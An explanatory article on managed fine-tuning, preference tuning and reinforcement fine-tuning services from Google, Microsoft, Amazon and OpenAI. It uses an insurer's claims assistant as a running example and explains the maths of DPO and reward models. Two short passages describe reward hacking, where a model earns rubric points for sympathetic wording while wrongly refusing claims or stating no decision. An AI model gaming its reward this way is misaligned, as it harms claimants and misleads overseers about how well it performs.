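# Fine-tuning and RLHF as managed cloud services: how they work and what customers control

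## What a managed tuning service is and which decisions it divides

A managed tuning service is a cloud product that lets a customer further train a large AI model on the provider's computers. The customer sends in training material, the provider carries out the training, and the customer uses the resulting model over the internet. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and the AI company Thinking Machines have all offered such services. The customer does not have to buy chips or run a training cluster, but shares control of the model with the provider. How they divide that control varies a good deal between services.

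### Where the customer's training comes in

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. Developers build one in stages. The first large training run, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training comes next and needs far less computing but much more human labour. It shapes how the model behaves, including whether it follows instructions, what tone it takes and what it refuses.

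Tuning by a customer is additional post-training. Here, the base model is the model the customer starts from, whatever training it has already had. Researchers often reserve that term for a model that has only been pre-trained, and the Safety Report does too. The commercial models that customers tune have usually been through their developer's own post-training, so the customer is adjusting behaviour that the developer has already shaped. Alignment, in the sense of how far a model's behaviour matches what a given party wants, therefore involves at least two parties, the developer and the customer, and they may want different things.

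### What the customer supplies

An insurer might want a model to act as a claims assistant. It would read a claim, recommend whether to pay it, refuse it or refer it to a human adjuster, and draft the letter.

For supervised fine-tuning, the insurer supplies example prompts paired with the answers it wants. Each pair might be a past claim and the recommendation and letter that an experienced adjuster wrote for it. Training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and suggests starting with 50, while Google Cloud describes hundreds to thousands as typical. The answers can also come from another model. OpenAI suggests collecting a large model's best answers and training a smaller, cheaper model on them, a technique called distillation.

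*Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on warranty claims clearly beat commercial general-purpose models. In about 80% of the evaluated cases, its output was nearly identical to the corrective action on record. Agreement with the record is a limited test, though, because a model that has learned to copy past decisions will copy the bad ones too.

*RLHF Tuning with Vertex AI* (Huizenga and Wang, 2024) describes the version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that Google sold at the time. One or more models write several answers to the same prompt, and human raters rank them from best to worst. If an insurer's adjuster ranks four draft letters, the ranking yields six pairs, each with a better and a worse letter. The service uses these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. The insurer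 also supplies a separate set of prompts without answers. The main model writes an answer to each, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The adjusters' rankings therefore affect the main model indirectly, through the reward model's predictions of what they would prefer.

Preference tuning uses the same kind of judgement without a reward model. The insurer supplies a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and training makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The model writes no new answers during this training, so it learns only from the pairs in the file. Both OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* and Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommend supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers first.

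For reinforcement fine-tuning, the insurer supplies prompts and a grader, the code or model that scores answers during training (Amazon calls it a reward function). The model generates several answers to each claim, the grader scores them, and the provider's software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The insurer's grader might use one line of code to compare the recommendation with the adjuster's, then have another model score the letter against a written rubric. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* includes a worked example of this kind of grader for security questionnaires, in which each part counts for half the score.

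Reinforcement fine-tuning needs fewer examples, often dozens to a few hundred prompts by Google Cloud's estimate, but it places stricter requirements on the task. OpenAI warns that it cannot help a model that never succeeds, because there is no good answer to reinforce. Amazon Web Services' *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* similarly recommends trying supervised fine-tuning first if the scores are always zero, and says the training may be unnecessary if they already exceed 95%.

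Training can also reward bad reasoning when the model guesses correctly, as an assistant often will if it can only recommend paying, refusing or referring a claim. OpenAI suggests asking for something harder to guess, so the insurer could require the policy clause that decides the claim. A model can also learn to score well without doing what the grader's author wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a rubric gives points for sympathy, the assistant may wrongly refuse claims but still earn points for sympathetic wording.

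### Reinforcement learning, mostly without the human feedback

In most services now sold as reinforcement learning, code or another model scores the answers. Readers who know reinforcement learning through RLHF may expect people to do the scoring.

Amazon announced reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock, its managed model platform, in December 2025. It said the technique uses "feedback from either humans or another model", but the reward functions developers could choose were AI-based, rule-based or ready-made templates. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* describes two options: the customer's own code, labelled "verifiable rewards", or a model acting as judge, labelled "AI feedback". Google Cloud has four kinds of scorer. One matches text against a reference answer, one uses a Gemini model as a judge, one runs the customer's Python code, and one sends each answer to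 a web address the customer controls.

The insurer could in principle have its adjusters score the answers sent to that web address, but this would be impractical. With 200 claims and, say, eight answers to each, a single pass through the data produces 1,600 answers to score, and AWS advises customers to write reward functions that finish in seconds.

Human judgement still enters the process, but earlier, through the rubric, the reference answers and the preference pairs that Google Cloud describes as human feedback data. But the preference file has the same format whether a person or a model chose the better response.

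### One job, from upload to deployment

Suppose the insurer picks supervised fine-tuning on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. The steps below follow Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. The two content checks come from Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an older page that covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.

| Step | What the insurer does | What Microsoft does |
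|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Selects past claims and writes them out as prompts and answers | Sets the file format and size limit; refuses jobs with fewer than 10 examples |
| Choose | Picks a base model, a method and a price tier | Decides which models are available, and which methods for each |
| Upload | Sends the file | Checks the format, then screens the content for violence, hate, sexual material and self-harm; fails the job if it finds too much |
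| Configure | Sets the number of passes through the data, the batch size and the learning rate, or accepts the defaults | Fixes the underlying training technique |
| Train | Watches the error and accuracy curves | Queues the job, runs it on its own machines, and saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights at that point) after each pass |
| Check | Waits | Simulates conversations with the tuned model; withholds it from deployment if harmful answers are too frequent |
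| Evaluate | Tries the model, or one of the last three checkpoints, on claims it kept out of training | Supplies the training metrics |
| Deploy | Starts the deployment and pays an hourly hosting fee | Hosts the model and answers requests; removes a deployment after 15 idle days, though the tuned model itself remains |

The training takes minutes to hours, and most of the insurer's work comes before it. Microsoft warns that training on a large amount of unpruned internal data can make a model perform worse than expected. OpenAI tells customers to build their tests before spending anything on fine-tuning, and to hold back part of the dataset for testing. Without those tests, the insurer can't reliably tell whether the tuned model is better than the one it started with.

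The price tier determines where the data goes. Microsoft's standard tier keeps training in the customer's chosen region. The cheaper global tier copies the data and the weights to wherever there is spare capacity, which may rule it out for an insurer with medical records in its claims files.

A reinforcement job follows the same outline. The insurer uploads a grader along with the data, and the provider's system repeatedly samples responses, scores them and updates the model until the data runs out or the insurer stops the job at a checkpoint it likes.

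### Changing behaviour without training

Tuning is one of several ways to change what the claims assistant does, and it is rarely the first to try. Three others leave the model's weights unchanged. With prompting, the insurer writes better instructions and includes a few example decisions in every request. With retrieval, software looks up the relevant policy wording and adds it to the request. With a filter, a separate program checks requests and answers and blocks the unacceptable ones.

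A prompt changes a model's answers only while its text is in the request, whereas a tuned model keeps the change from one request to the next. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) overstates this difference when it says that prompting and retrieval "do not change model behavior". The prompt still matters after tuning, and Microsoft tells customers to use the same standing instructions after deployment as they used in training, or the model may not perform as expected.

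Google Cloud advises finding the best prompt first, then tuning if errors persist and there are at least about 100 labelled examples. One advantage of tuning is that requests are shorter, since they no longer have to include examples. This doesn't always save money, because from Gemini 3 onward Google charges 1.5 times the base model's price for using a tuned model, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. If all tokens cost the same, the insurer would have to cut the tokens in each exchange by a third to break even.

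Retrieval suits facts that change. Microsoft's *Understand Foundry capabilities* recommends it for applications that need real-time access to changing data, which surely includes an insurer's policy wordings and payout limits. The insurer can replace a document in a database in an afternoon, but a model tuned on last year's limits needs another training job. House style and habits of judgement change more slowly, so they are better candidates for tuning. The insurer can use both methods.

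Filters are the easiest of the three to confuse with the safety checks in a tuning job. Microsoft runs content filters on both the prompt and the answer by default, and customers can configure them for each deployment. A tuned model must also pass a separate safety test before deployment, and customers cannot change the thresholds for that test, whatever their filter settings. A filter can catch a bad answer, but it does not make the model less likely to produce another.

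### Six questions to ask of any service

Providers use much the same vocabulary for products that leave customers with very different powers. Six questions bring the differences out.

1. Who chooses the base model, and the stage of training at which the customer takes it up? Usually the provider draws up a list and the customer picks from it. The list can be short. Google's reinforcement service covers two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Bedrock's covers Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone may download and run. The stage matters because a checkpoint from before the developer's post-training would carry fewer of the developer's habits and refusals.

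2. Who defines a good answer? Mostly the customer, through examples, preferences or a grader. But the provider decides what form the definition can take. OpenAI tells customers to make sure that its grading options can handle their task at all, and a Bedrock customer who wants a model as judge selects one that Bedrock hosts.

3. Who chooses the training algorithm? On Bedrock, AWS does: every reinforcement job uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. Microsoft likewise settles on LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the LoRA adapter, in place of the full model. Amazon's other platform, SageMaker, is for machine-learning teams, and there a customer can write the training loop while Amazon runs the chips, an option that AWS's *Model customization on Amazon SageMaker AI* calls training sessions.

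4. Who can block the data or the finished model? OpenAI screens training files automatically. It also tests finished models in 13 categories of harm, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. A claims assistant sounds harmless enough, but an insurer's files describe injuries and assaults as a matter of course, and it is easy to imagine a screen for violence tripping on them.

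5. Who holds the weights, and where may they run? For models that Microsoft serves through its serverless interface, the customer has exclusive use of the tuned version and can delete it, but cannot download it. Google runs tuned Gemini models from its own endpoints. On SageMaker, by contrast, AWS says that customers own the weights they get from tuning an open-weight model. Possession of an adapter alone would be worth little in any case, because it works only in combination with the original model.

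6. Who decides when the model is switched off? Providers set a retirement date, after which they stop running a model, and a tuned model generally goes when its base model goes. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, along with every fine-tuned version of it, on January 14, 2027. Microsoft, which sets separate dates for the end of training and the end of deployment, has given March 31, 2027 as the deployment date for the August 2024 version of the same model. An insurer that tuned that version would keep its assistant eleven weeks longer with Microsoft than with the company that made it.

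## Google Vertex AI: from human feedback to preference tuning

Google began selling RLHF to cloud customers in May 2023, through its machine-learning platform Vertex AI. In *Generative AI support on Vertex AI is now generally available*, Yang (2023), then a vice president at Google Cloud, claimed it was the first enterprise platform to do so. Google has since renamed the platform and no longer lists RLHF among its tuning methods. Customers who have human judgements to train on can now use preference tuning, which uses much the same data but doesn't train a reward model.

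### The pipeline Google sold

By January 2024, according to Huizenga and Wang, the service supported Google's commercial PaLM 2 models and two open-weight families, Google's FLAN-T5 and Meta's Llama 2. The customer supplied the prompts and rankings, and could set separate learning rates for the reward model and the main model. Google ran the two training phases across many machines with Nvidia chips or its own TPUs, and that engineering was probably most of what the customer was paying for.

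The reward model receives the rankings from the insurer's adjusters as pairs of letters. Each pair records which letter is better, but not by how much. The model has to use these pairs to assign each letter a number, r.

Huizenga and Wang describe the aim only in words: the scores should agree with the rankings as much as possible. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

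P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two letters have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring letter 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the choice people made. With a gap of 1, this penalty is 0.31 if the adjuster chose the higher-scoring letter and 1.31 if they chose the other.

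The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of them. A reward of 3 is meaningful only when compared with the reward for another answer to the same prompt.

Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write letters that the reward model scores highly. This risks reward hacking, because the reward model has only learned from the kinds of letter that adjusters ranked. It might give high scores to letters that express sympathy without stating a decision.

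The standard objective therefore charges the main model for drifting away from its starting point. Training maximises the average of:

r(y) − β × d(y), where d(y) = ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here y is an answer, p(y) is the probability that the model in training writes it, and p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes it. The drift d(y) is positive if the answer has become more likely. Its average over the model's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number β (beta) controls how strongly drift is penalized.

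Suppose a letter gets a reward of 2.0, but the model has become 20 times as likely to write it. Its drift is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and the letter's final score is 1.7. A plainer letter with a reward of 1.8 and no drift scores higher.

The customer ends up with a tuned version of the main model. Huizenga and Wang report one trial by the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, which wanted a model to write résumés. Human-resources experts judged whether each résumé was good enough for production. The pass rate was 70% for the untuned PaLM 2 model, 76% with supervised fine-tuning on 4,000 examples, and 87% with RLHF using 4,000 preference examples and 1,500 prompts.

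By those figures, RLHF cut the failures by more than half. But Huizenga and Wang don't give the number of résumés or say whether the experts knew which model had written them. If there were 100 résumés per model, the gain from supervised fine-tuning could easily be due to chance, and the further gain from RLHF would be of borderline statistical significance.

### What became of it

Google seems to have let the pipeline lapse with little announcement. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* for March to December 2024 don't mention its closure, but they do show Google moving its tuning customers to Gemini, PaLM's successor. Supervised fine-tuning for Gemini arrived in April 2024 and became generally available for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash that September.

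In June 2025 Google Cloud deprecated the generative AI module of its Python library, which contained the RLHF command, and scheduled its removal for June 24, 2026. Google renamed the platform on April 22, 2026, making Vertex AI part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list "Reinforcement Learning on Agent Platform" as the new name for "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)/Reinforcement Learning (RL) on Vertex AI".

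Google no longer trains a reward model on the customer's rankings in any of the three main tuning methods Google Cloud lists, which are supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement fine-tuning. In reinforcement fine-tuning, which Google released in preview for Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026, the customer's code or another model does the scoring.

### Preference tuning for Gemini

*Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, identifies the method as DPO and the first models as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. It was probably published between June 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Flash came out, and April 2026, when Google renamed the platform.

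It is less clear which newer models support preference tuning. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* includes sample code that tunes Gemini 3.5 Flash, but this doesn't guarantee that the model is supported. In October and November 2026, Google Cloud announced that supervised fine-tuning was generally available for four Gemini 3 models but did not mention preference tuning. A customer would be wise to check the current model list before paying adjusters to compare letters.

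The prompt in each training example is a text conversation that ends with the user's turn, plus optional standing instructions. Google Cloud's *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models* suggests thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons and scores as sources of preference data. Thumbs ratings take some extra work because the insurer needs both a liked and a disliked answer to the same prompt, and most users see only one answer.

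Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. It allows up to 10 million, but also limits the file to 1 GB, which would leave about 100 bytes per example at that maximum. A claim of 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with two letters of 400 tokens each takes up about 15,000 bytes, so the insurer could fit around 65,000 examples in the file. No example may exceed 131,072 tokens. For billing, Google counts the prompt twice and adds the completions, so each of the insurer's examples would count as 6,800 tokens.

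Google recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning, which typically takes one or two passes through the data, and then continuing from the resulting checkpoint with preference tuning. The formula used in preference tuning helps explain why there are two steps.

### How DPO does without a reward model

Researchers at Stanford University derived DPO in 2023 from the two formulas above. They started from a known result: for any given reward and any β above zero, there is an exact expression for the model that makes the best trade between reward and drift. It gives each answer a probability proportional to:

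p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

The best model starts from the old probabilities and scales them exponentially with the reward. A smaller β strengthens this effect. If one letter's reward is 1 point above another's, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

The same expression works in reverse. If a model is the best possible one for some reward, that reward must equal β × d(y) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards, so the constant cancels out. That means drift can stand in for reward, and the main model can learn from the pairs directly:

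loss = −ln σ(β × [d(chosen) − d(rejected)])

At the start of training the model has not drifted, so both values of d are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose after some training d is +2 for the chosen letter and −1 for the rejected one. The model is now about 7 times as likely to write the chosen letter as it was at the start, and about a third as likely to write the rejected one. The difference between the two values of d is 3, which becomes 0.3 when multiplied by a β of 0.1. σ(0.3) is 0.57, so the loss is about 0.55.

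With β at 0.5, the same drift would have cut the loss to 0.20. With β at 0.1, the bracket would have to reach 15 to cut the loss that far. This is why Google warns that a lower β means more aggressive updates. It recommends a value between 0.01 and 0.5.

In RLHF, setting β to zero removes the penalty for drift, so the model is trained only to maximize reward. But in DPO, it multiplies everything inside the bracket by zero, so the loss stays at 0.69 whatever the model does. Google therefore tells customers that a beta of 0 stops the model from learning.

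The formula also has a weakness that bears on Google's two-step advice. The loss depends only on the gap between the two letters' drifts, so drifts of −1 and −4 give the same loss as +2 and −1. With the first pair, the model has become less likely to write either letter, including the one the adjusters preferred. Doing supervised fine-tuning first makes the preferred letters more likely, which gives preference tuning a better starting point. It doesn't rule out the problem, so the insurer still needs to read what the tuned model writes.

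### What the customer gains and loses

Preference tuning is a much simpler job than RLHF. Google trains one model instead of two, and the customer needs no separate file of prompts and has fewer settings to get wrong. There is also no reward model for the main model to exploit, though it can still pick up accidental patterns in the pairs, such as a preference for longer letters.

With preference tuning, the customer loses a reward model that it could examine separately. Before tuning the main model, an insurer could hold back a few hundred pairs and count how often the reward model's scores agreed with its adjusters. It could also add a paragraph of empty sympathy to a letter and see whether the score went up. In preference tuning, the only measurements Google promises during the job are the loss on the training data and, if the customer supplies a validation file, the loss on that, so the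 insurer has to try the tuned model to find out what it has learned.

A reward model would also be useful after training. It could choose the best of several drafts, flag weak letters in daily use, or help train a replacement when the base model is retired. Customers may not have been able to do all of this, because Huizenga and Wang don't describe any way to export the reward model. Customers can reuse the pairs under either method.

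In principle, a model trained with DPO can still be used to score text, because β × d(y) works as a reward. To score a letter this way, the insurer would need the probability that the tuned model and the starting model each assign to it, even if neither wrote it. A customer can calculate these probabilities with the weights of both models, but otherwise can get them only if the provider's interface returns them.

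The insurer could also rebuild something close to the old pipeline. Google's reinforcement fine-tuning accepts scores from a program that the customer hosts on Cloud Run, Google's service for running customers' code. That program could be a reward model trained on the adjusters' pairs, which would make the process RLHF in effect. The insurer would keep the reward model but would have to build it, which Google used to do. It would also have to rescale the model's scores to between −1 and 1, the range Google expects, and score a lot of letters. The sample job in Google Cloud's *Quickstart* draws 16 answers per prompt and makes 15 passes, or 48,000 answers for 200 prompts.

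### Tuning open-weight models

Google added managed supervised fine-tuning for open-weight models in August 2025, according to Google Cloud. *From research to production*, a tutorial on its developer forum, lists five of Meta's Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Customers can train either an adapter or all the weights for the three largest models, while the two smallest allow only full training. Google charges for the hardware time the job uses.

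The tutorial follows a published recipe called MetaMath, which trains a model on worked answers to mathematics problems. It trains all the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for three passes over the data and reports about 68.8% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The MetaMath paper reports a similar result with an older Llama model. This is decent evidence that the service runs a standard recipe correctly, but not that it trains models better than a customer could elsewhere.

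The more important difference is that Google saves the weights in the customer's own storage, and the tutorial copies them to another machine with a single command. One of the five models is also available without Meta's instruction training, so a customer can start from a model that has only been pre-trained. Neither option exists for Gemini. However, Google announced only supervised fine-tuning for these models, so an insurer that wanted to use its preference pairs on Llama would have to download the weights and run DPO itself.

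### The six questions

| Question | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the base model and its stage? | Google offers a list of models that it has already post-trained | Google offers a list, including one model with pre-training only |
| Who defines a good answer? | The customer, through examples, pairs or reward functions | The customer, through examples |
| Who chooses the algorithm? | Google; the customer adjusts settings such as beta and adapter size | Google; for some models the customer picks adapter or full training |
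| Who can block the data or model? | Google, which monitors use for abuse | Google while it hosts the model, but not once the customer has a copy |
| Who holds the weights, and where do they run? | Google, on its own endpoints | The customer, anywhere |
| Who switches the model off? | Google, by retiring the base model | The customer, once it has a copy |

Google has announced tuning for fewer of its strongest models in recent generations. In 2024 and 2025 customers could tune Gemini 1.5 Pro and then 2.5 Pro, which were among Google's strongest models. For the Gemini 3 generation, Google has announced tuning only for Flash and Flash-Lite models, its faster and cheaper lines. It released four Gemini 4 models in October and November 2026 without announcing tuning for any of them.

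Google's instructions for preference tuning limit the size and format of the data, but mention neither a content screen nor a safety test like Microsoft's. Google may have checks that it doesn't publicize. It monitors requests for abuse and can take action against a customer's entire cloud project. Since November 2026, customers have been able to label Gemini requests with an anonymous identifier for each end user, so that one person's violations are less likely to block everyone else's access.

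Google now runs the standard Gemini 3.8 Flash in Canada for customers whose data has to stay there, but it serves tuned versions only from its US, EU and global endpoints. A Canadian insurer with strict residency rules could therefore use the standard model but not a tuned version.

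## OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 2023 to 2027

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which lets customers upload a file and start a training job. On January 6, 2027, the last customers with access will lose the ability to start jobs. On January 14, OpenAI will shut down the last of the models they could tune.

### How the service grew

In August 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, then its main low-cost chat model. Customers could already tune its older GPT-3 models. In an example from OpenAI, training for three passes through a file of 100,000 tokens cost $2.40. Customers then paid separately for the tokens the tuned model read and wrote. OpenAI said that a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo could match the more capable GPT-4 on some narrow tasks, and that early testers had cut their prompts by up to 90% by training the instructions into the model.

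By April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). One was the job site Indeed, which tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain to job seekers why a vacancy might suit them. Tuning let Indeed cut the tokens in its prompts by 80%, and its messages to job seekers rose from under one million a month to about 20 million.

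OpenAI also reported large gains in quality, but these came from projects that a self-serve customer couldn't have run. Its engineers helped SK Telecom, a Korean phone company, tune GPT-4 for customer service, and satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. For Harvey, which makes legal software, OpenAI changed every step of the training process and added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data. Lawyers preferred the resulting model to GPT-4 in 97% of cases. OpenAI predicted that the vast majority of organisations would eventually develop customised models.

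In December 2024 OpenAI added preference tuning and, The Decoder reported, introduced reinforcement fine-tuning as a research programme. It opened reinforcement fine-tuning more widely in May 2025, on o4-mini, a small reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before answering). The announcement, *Fine-tuning updates* (Sharma, 2025), offered half-price training to customers who shared their datasets with OpenAI to help improve future models. In 2023 OpenAI had promised not to train other models on customers' tuning data.

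Early customers reported good results with reinforcement fine-tuning. According to VentureBeat, Accordance AI improved accuracy on tax analysis by 39%. Ambience Healthcare's model beat physicians by 12 points at assigning medical codes, but that figure doesn't show how much of the lead came from tuning.

OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (October 2025) mentions that dozens of customers were testing reinforcement fine-tuning on GPT-5 before a wider release. Seven months later, OpenAI announced that it was winding down its fine-tuning platform.

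### The three closing dates

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the page on which the company lists its retirements, sets out the closure in three steps.

| Date | Who can no longer start a training job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that had never run fine-tuning |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | Everyone else |

Customers who noticed the second step could easily avoid being affected by it. The 60 days before July 2 began on May 3, so a customer whose tuned model was idle when the closure began had eight weeks to send it a single request.

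OpenAI still gave the same three dates in November 2026. However, since August it has set retirement dates for the remaining tunable models, which brings forward the practical end of the service.

### When a tuned model stops running

The dates above only limit training. A model that a customer has already tuned keeps running until OpenAI retires its base model.

OpenAI's wording on when tuned models stop working is confusing. It says it will disable them only when the base model is "deprecated", but it normally uses that word for the announcement of a retirement and calls the actual end the shutdown. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) points out that tuned models whose bases OpenAI had deprecated in April were still answering requests in October, so the relevant date is the shutdown date.

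An older sentence, identified in the same article and still on OpenAI's page, could mislead customers more seriously. In two notices from 2023, OpenAI said that retiring certain base models would not affect their tuned versions. This exemption was real at the time. According to a developer's table in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, OpenAI shut down the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024 but scheduled its tuned versions to run until October 2026. So OpenAI was able to keep tuned models running for two years after withdrawing the base model from general use, but it has since chosen not to.

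On October 23, 2026, OpenAI shut down six groups of fine-tuned models. Four days later, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that the wider shutdown had gone ahead.

| Tuned versions of | Replacement OpenAI recommended |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-5.4 mini |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.4 nano |
| o4-mini | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| babbage-002 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| davinci-002 | GPT-5.4 mini |

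The loss of o4-mini also seems to have ended self-serve reinforcement fine-tuning ten weeks before the official closing date, because ordinary customers could not use the method on any other model.

### What happens to one customer

Suppose the insurer had built its claims assistant on a tuned GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI's fastest and cheapest model of that generation.

When the job finished, the insurer would have received a model name beginning with "ft:". A customer puts this name in its requests, and OpenAI's servers run the matching weights. In a sample job from OpenAI, ten passes through a tiny training file took about 15 minutes.

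On April 22, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.1 nano and its fine-tuned versions in six months. The insurer was allowed to train a replacement because it had fine-tuned before and used its model every day. The obvious choice was GPT-4.1 mini, which accepts the same training file.

Retraining would have given the insurer less extra time than it probably expected. On October 14, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the retrained model would outlast the old one by less than three months. If the insurer waited until the last permitted day to start a training job, it could use the new model for only about a week.

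OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave three months' notice for these four models and gave no reason, and that customers will have no OpenAI base model left to retrain on.

The insurer can keep everything it supplied: the past claims, the adjusters' answers and the test cases it held back. If it has written a grader, it can reuse the code and the rubric, though another provider may want them in a different format. It should also have saved any tests it built in OpenAI's Evals product, which OpenAI scheduled to close on November 30, 2026. Before the shutdown it could have recorded the tuned model's answers to a large set of claims, to compare with the answers from whatever replaced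 it. It can't move the model to another provider because it can't keep the weights.

The insurer cannot tune GPT-5.4 nano, although OpenAI calls it the "recommended replacement base model" for a tuned GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI lists only the three GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning and has said it will not add any more during the wind-down. The recommendation is to send the same requests to an untuned model.

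The insurer would not be able to stay on GPT-5.4 nano for long either. On October 1, three weeks before the tuned model stopped, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5.4 nano on April 1, 2027. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6 Luna instead.

The move also changes the insurer's costs. If tuning had cut its prompts by 80%, as it did for Indeed, putting the instructions and examples back would make them five times as long. The new model's price per input token would have to be no more than a fifth of the old one to keep input costs from rising. Digital Matters reports that GPT-6 Luna is cheaper per token than the four models ending in January, but it also reasons by default, which can slow answers and add to the cost. The insurer would need to run its held-back claims through the new model to see whether the switch is worthwhile.

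### OpenAI's reasons and its customers' objections

OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models", that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it was therefore "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". A year earlier, OpenAI had been recommending fine-tuning to businesses, comparing an ordinary GPT model to a store-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

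OpenAI gave a separate reason for the October shutdowns, saying it wanted "to improve reliability and simplify model selection". One developer in the *Deprecation notice* thread replied that this was not good enough for people who had spent a disproportionate amount of time on their tuned models. Another planned to move to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models before tuning with OpenAI again.

In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer with tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money spent on them had been wasted. Another poster expected six months' warning before the GPT-4.1 models closed, but the actual notice was shorter.

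The objection most relevant to OpenAI's argument comes from *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, where a developer who tunes GPT-4.1 to write fictional characters says that prompts and retrieval don't give the characters a consistent personality. A few forum posts can't show how common such cases are, and people who were happy to give up tuning had little reason to post.

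### Do better models make tuning unnecessary?

OpenAI's argument is plausible for much of the service's original use. In 2023 the company advertised fine-tuning as a way to make a model follow instructions, format its output reliably and keep to a brand's tone. If a newer model does these things when prompted, most customers would rather write a prompt than fine-tune a model.

The argument is weaker for the insurer. Its adjusters' judgement is spread across thousands of past decisions, and even a model that follows instructions better can't follow a rule nobody has written down. The insurer could put examples in the prompt instead, but at 3,400 tokens for each claim and its letter, 100 examples would add 340,000 tokens to every request.

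Pointing to falling demand is also somewhat circular, because OpenAI never opened a model newer than the GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025, to self-serve supervised fine-tuning. By the spring of 2026, customers were choosing between a tuned GPT-4.1 and an untuned GPT-5.5. Many would sensibly choose GPT-5.5, but self-serve customers had no way to find out whether a tuned GPT-5.5 would have been better still.

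Google was still adding Gemini 3 models to its tuning service in November 2026, which suggests that some demand remains. Its choice of the cheaper model lines is consistent with the idea that tuning is now mostly useful for making small models perform well.

Two people quoted by Sawers think the market has moved away from fine-tuning for practical reasons. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, says tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, says a small group of companies, such as the coding firms Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around the model. Arize has an interest in that second kind of work, as does Tessl, the company that published Sawers's article. Still, Voss's account would explain why a self-serve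 product struggled, since its most committed users would have outgrown it and the rest would have stopped needing it.

Cost is the other likely explanation, although on that subject OpenAI has said only that prompting is cheaper for customers. One developer in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that the company wanted to save money, and another forum user blamed a shortage of chips. Saving money is a reasonable guess, because to serve a tuned model OpenAI has to keep an old base model available, perhaps for a handful of customers. Under the 2023 price list it charged for training and usage, so a tuned model that nobody used brought in nothing after training. OpenAI also says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, which suggests the old models could keep running if someone paid enough.

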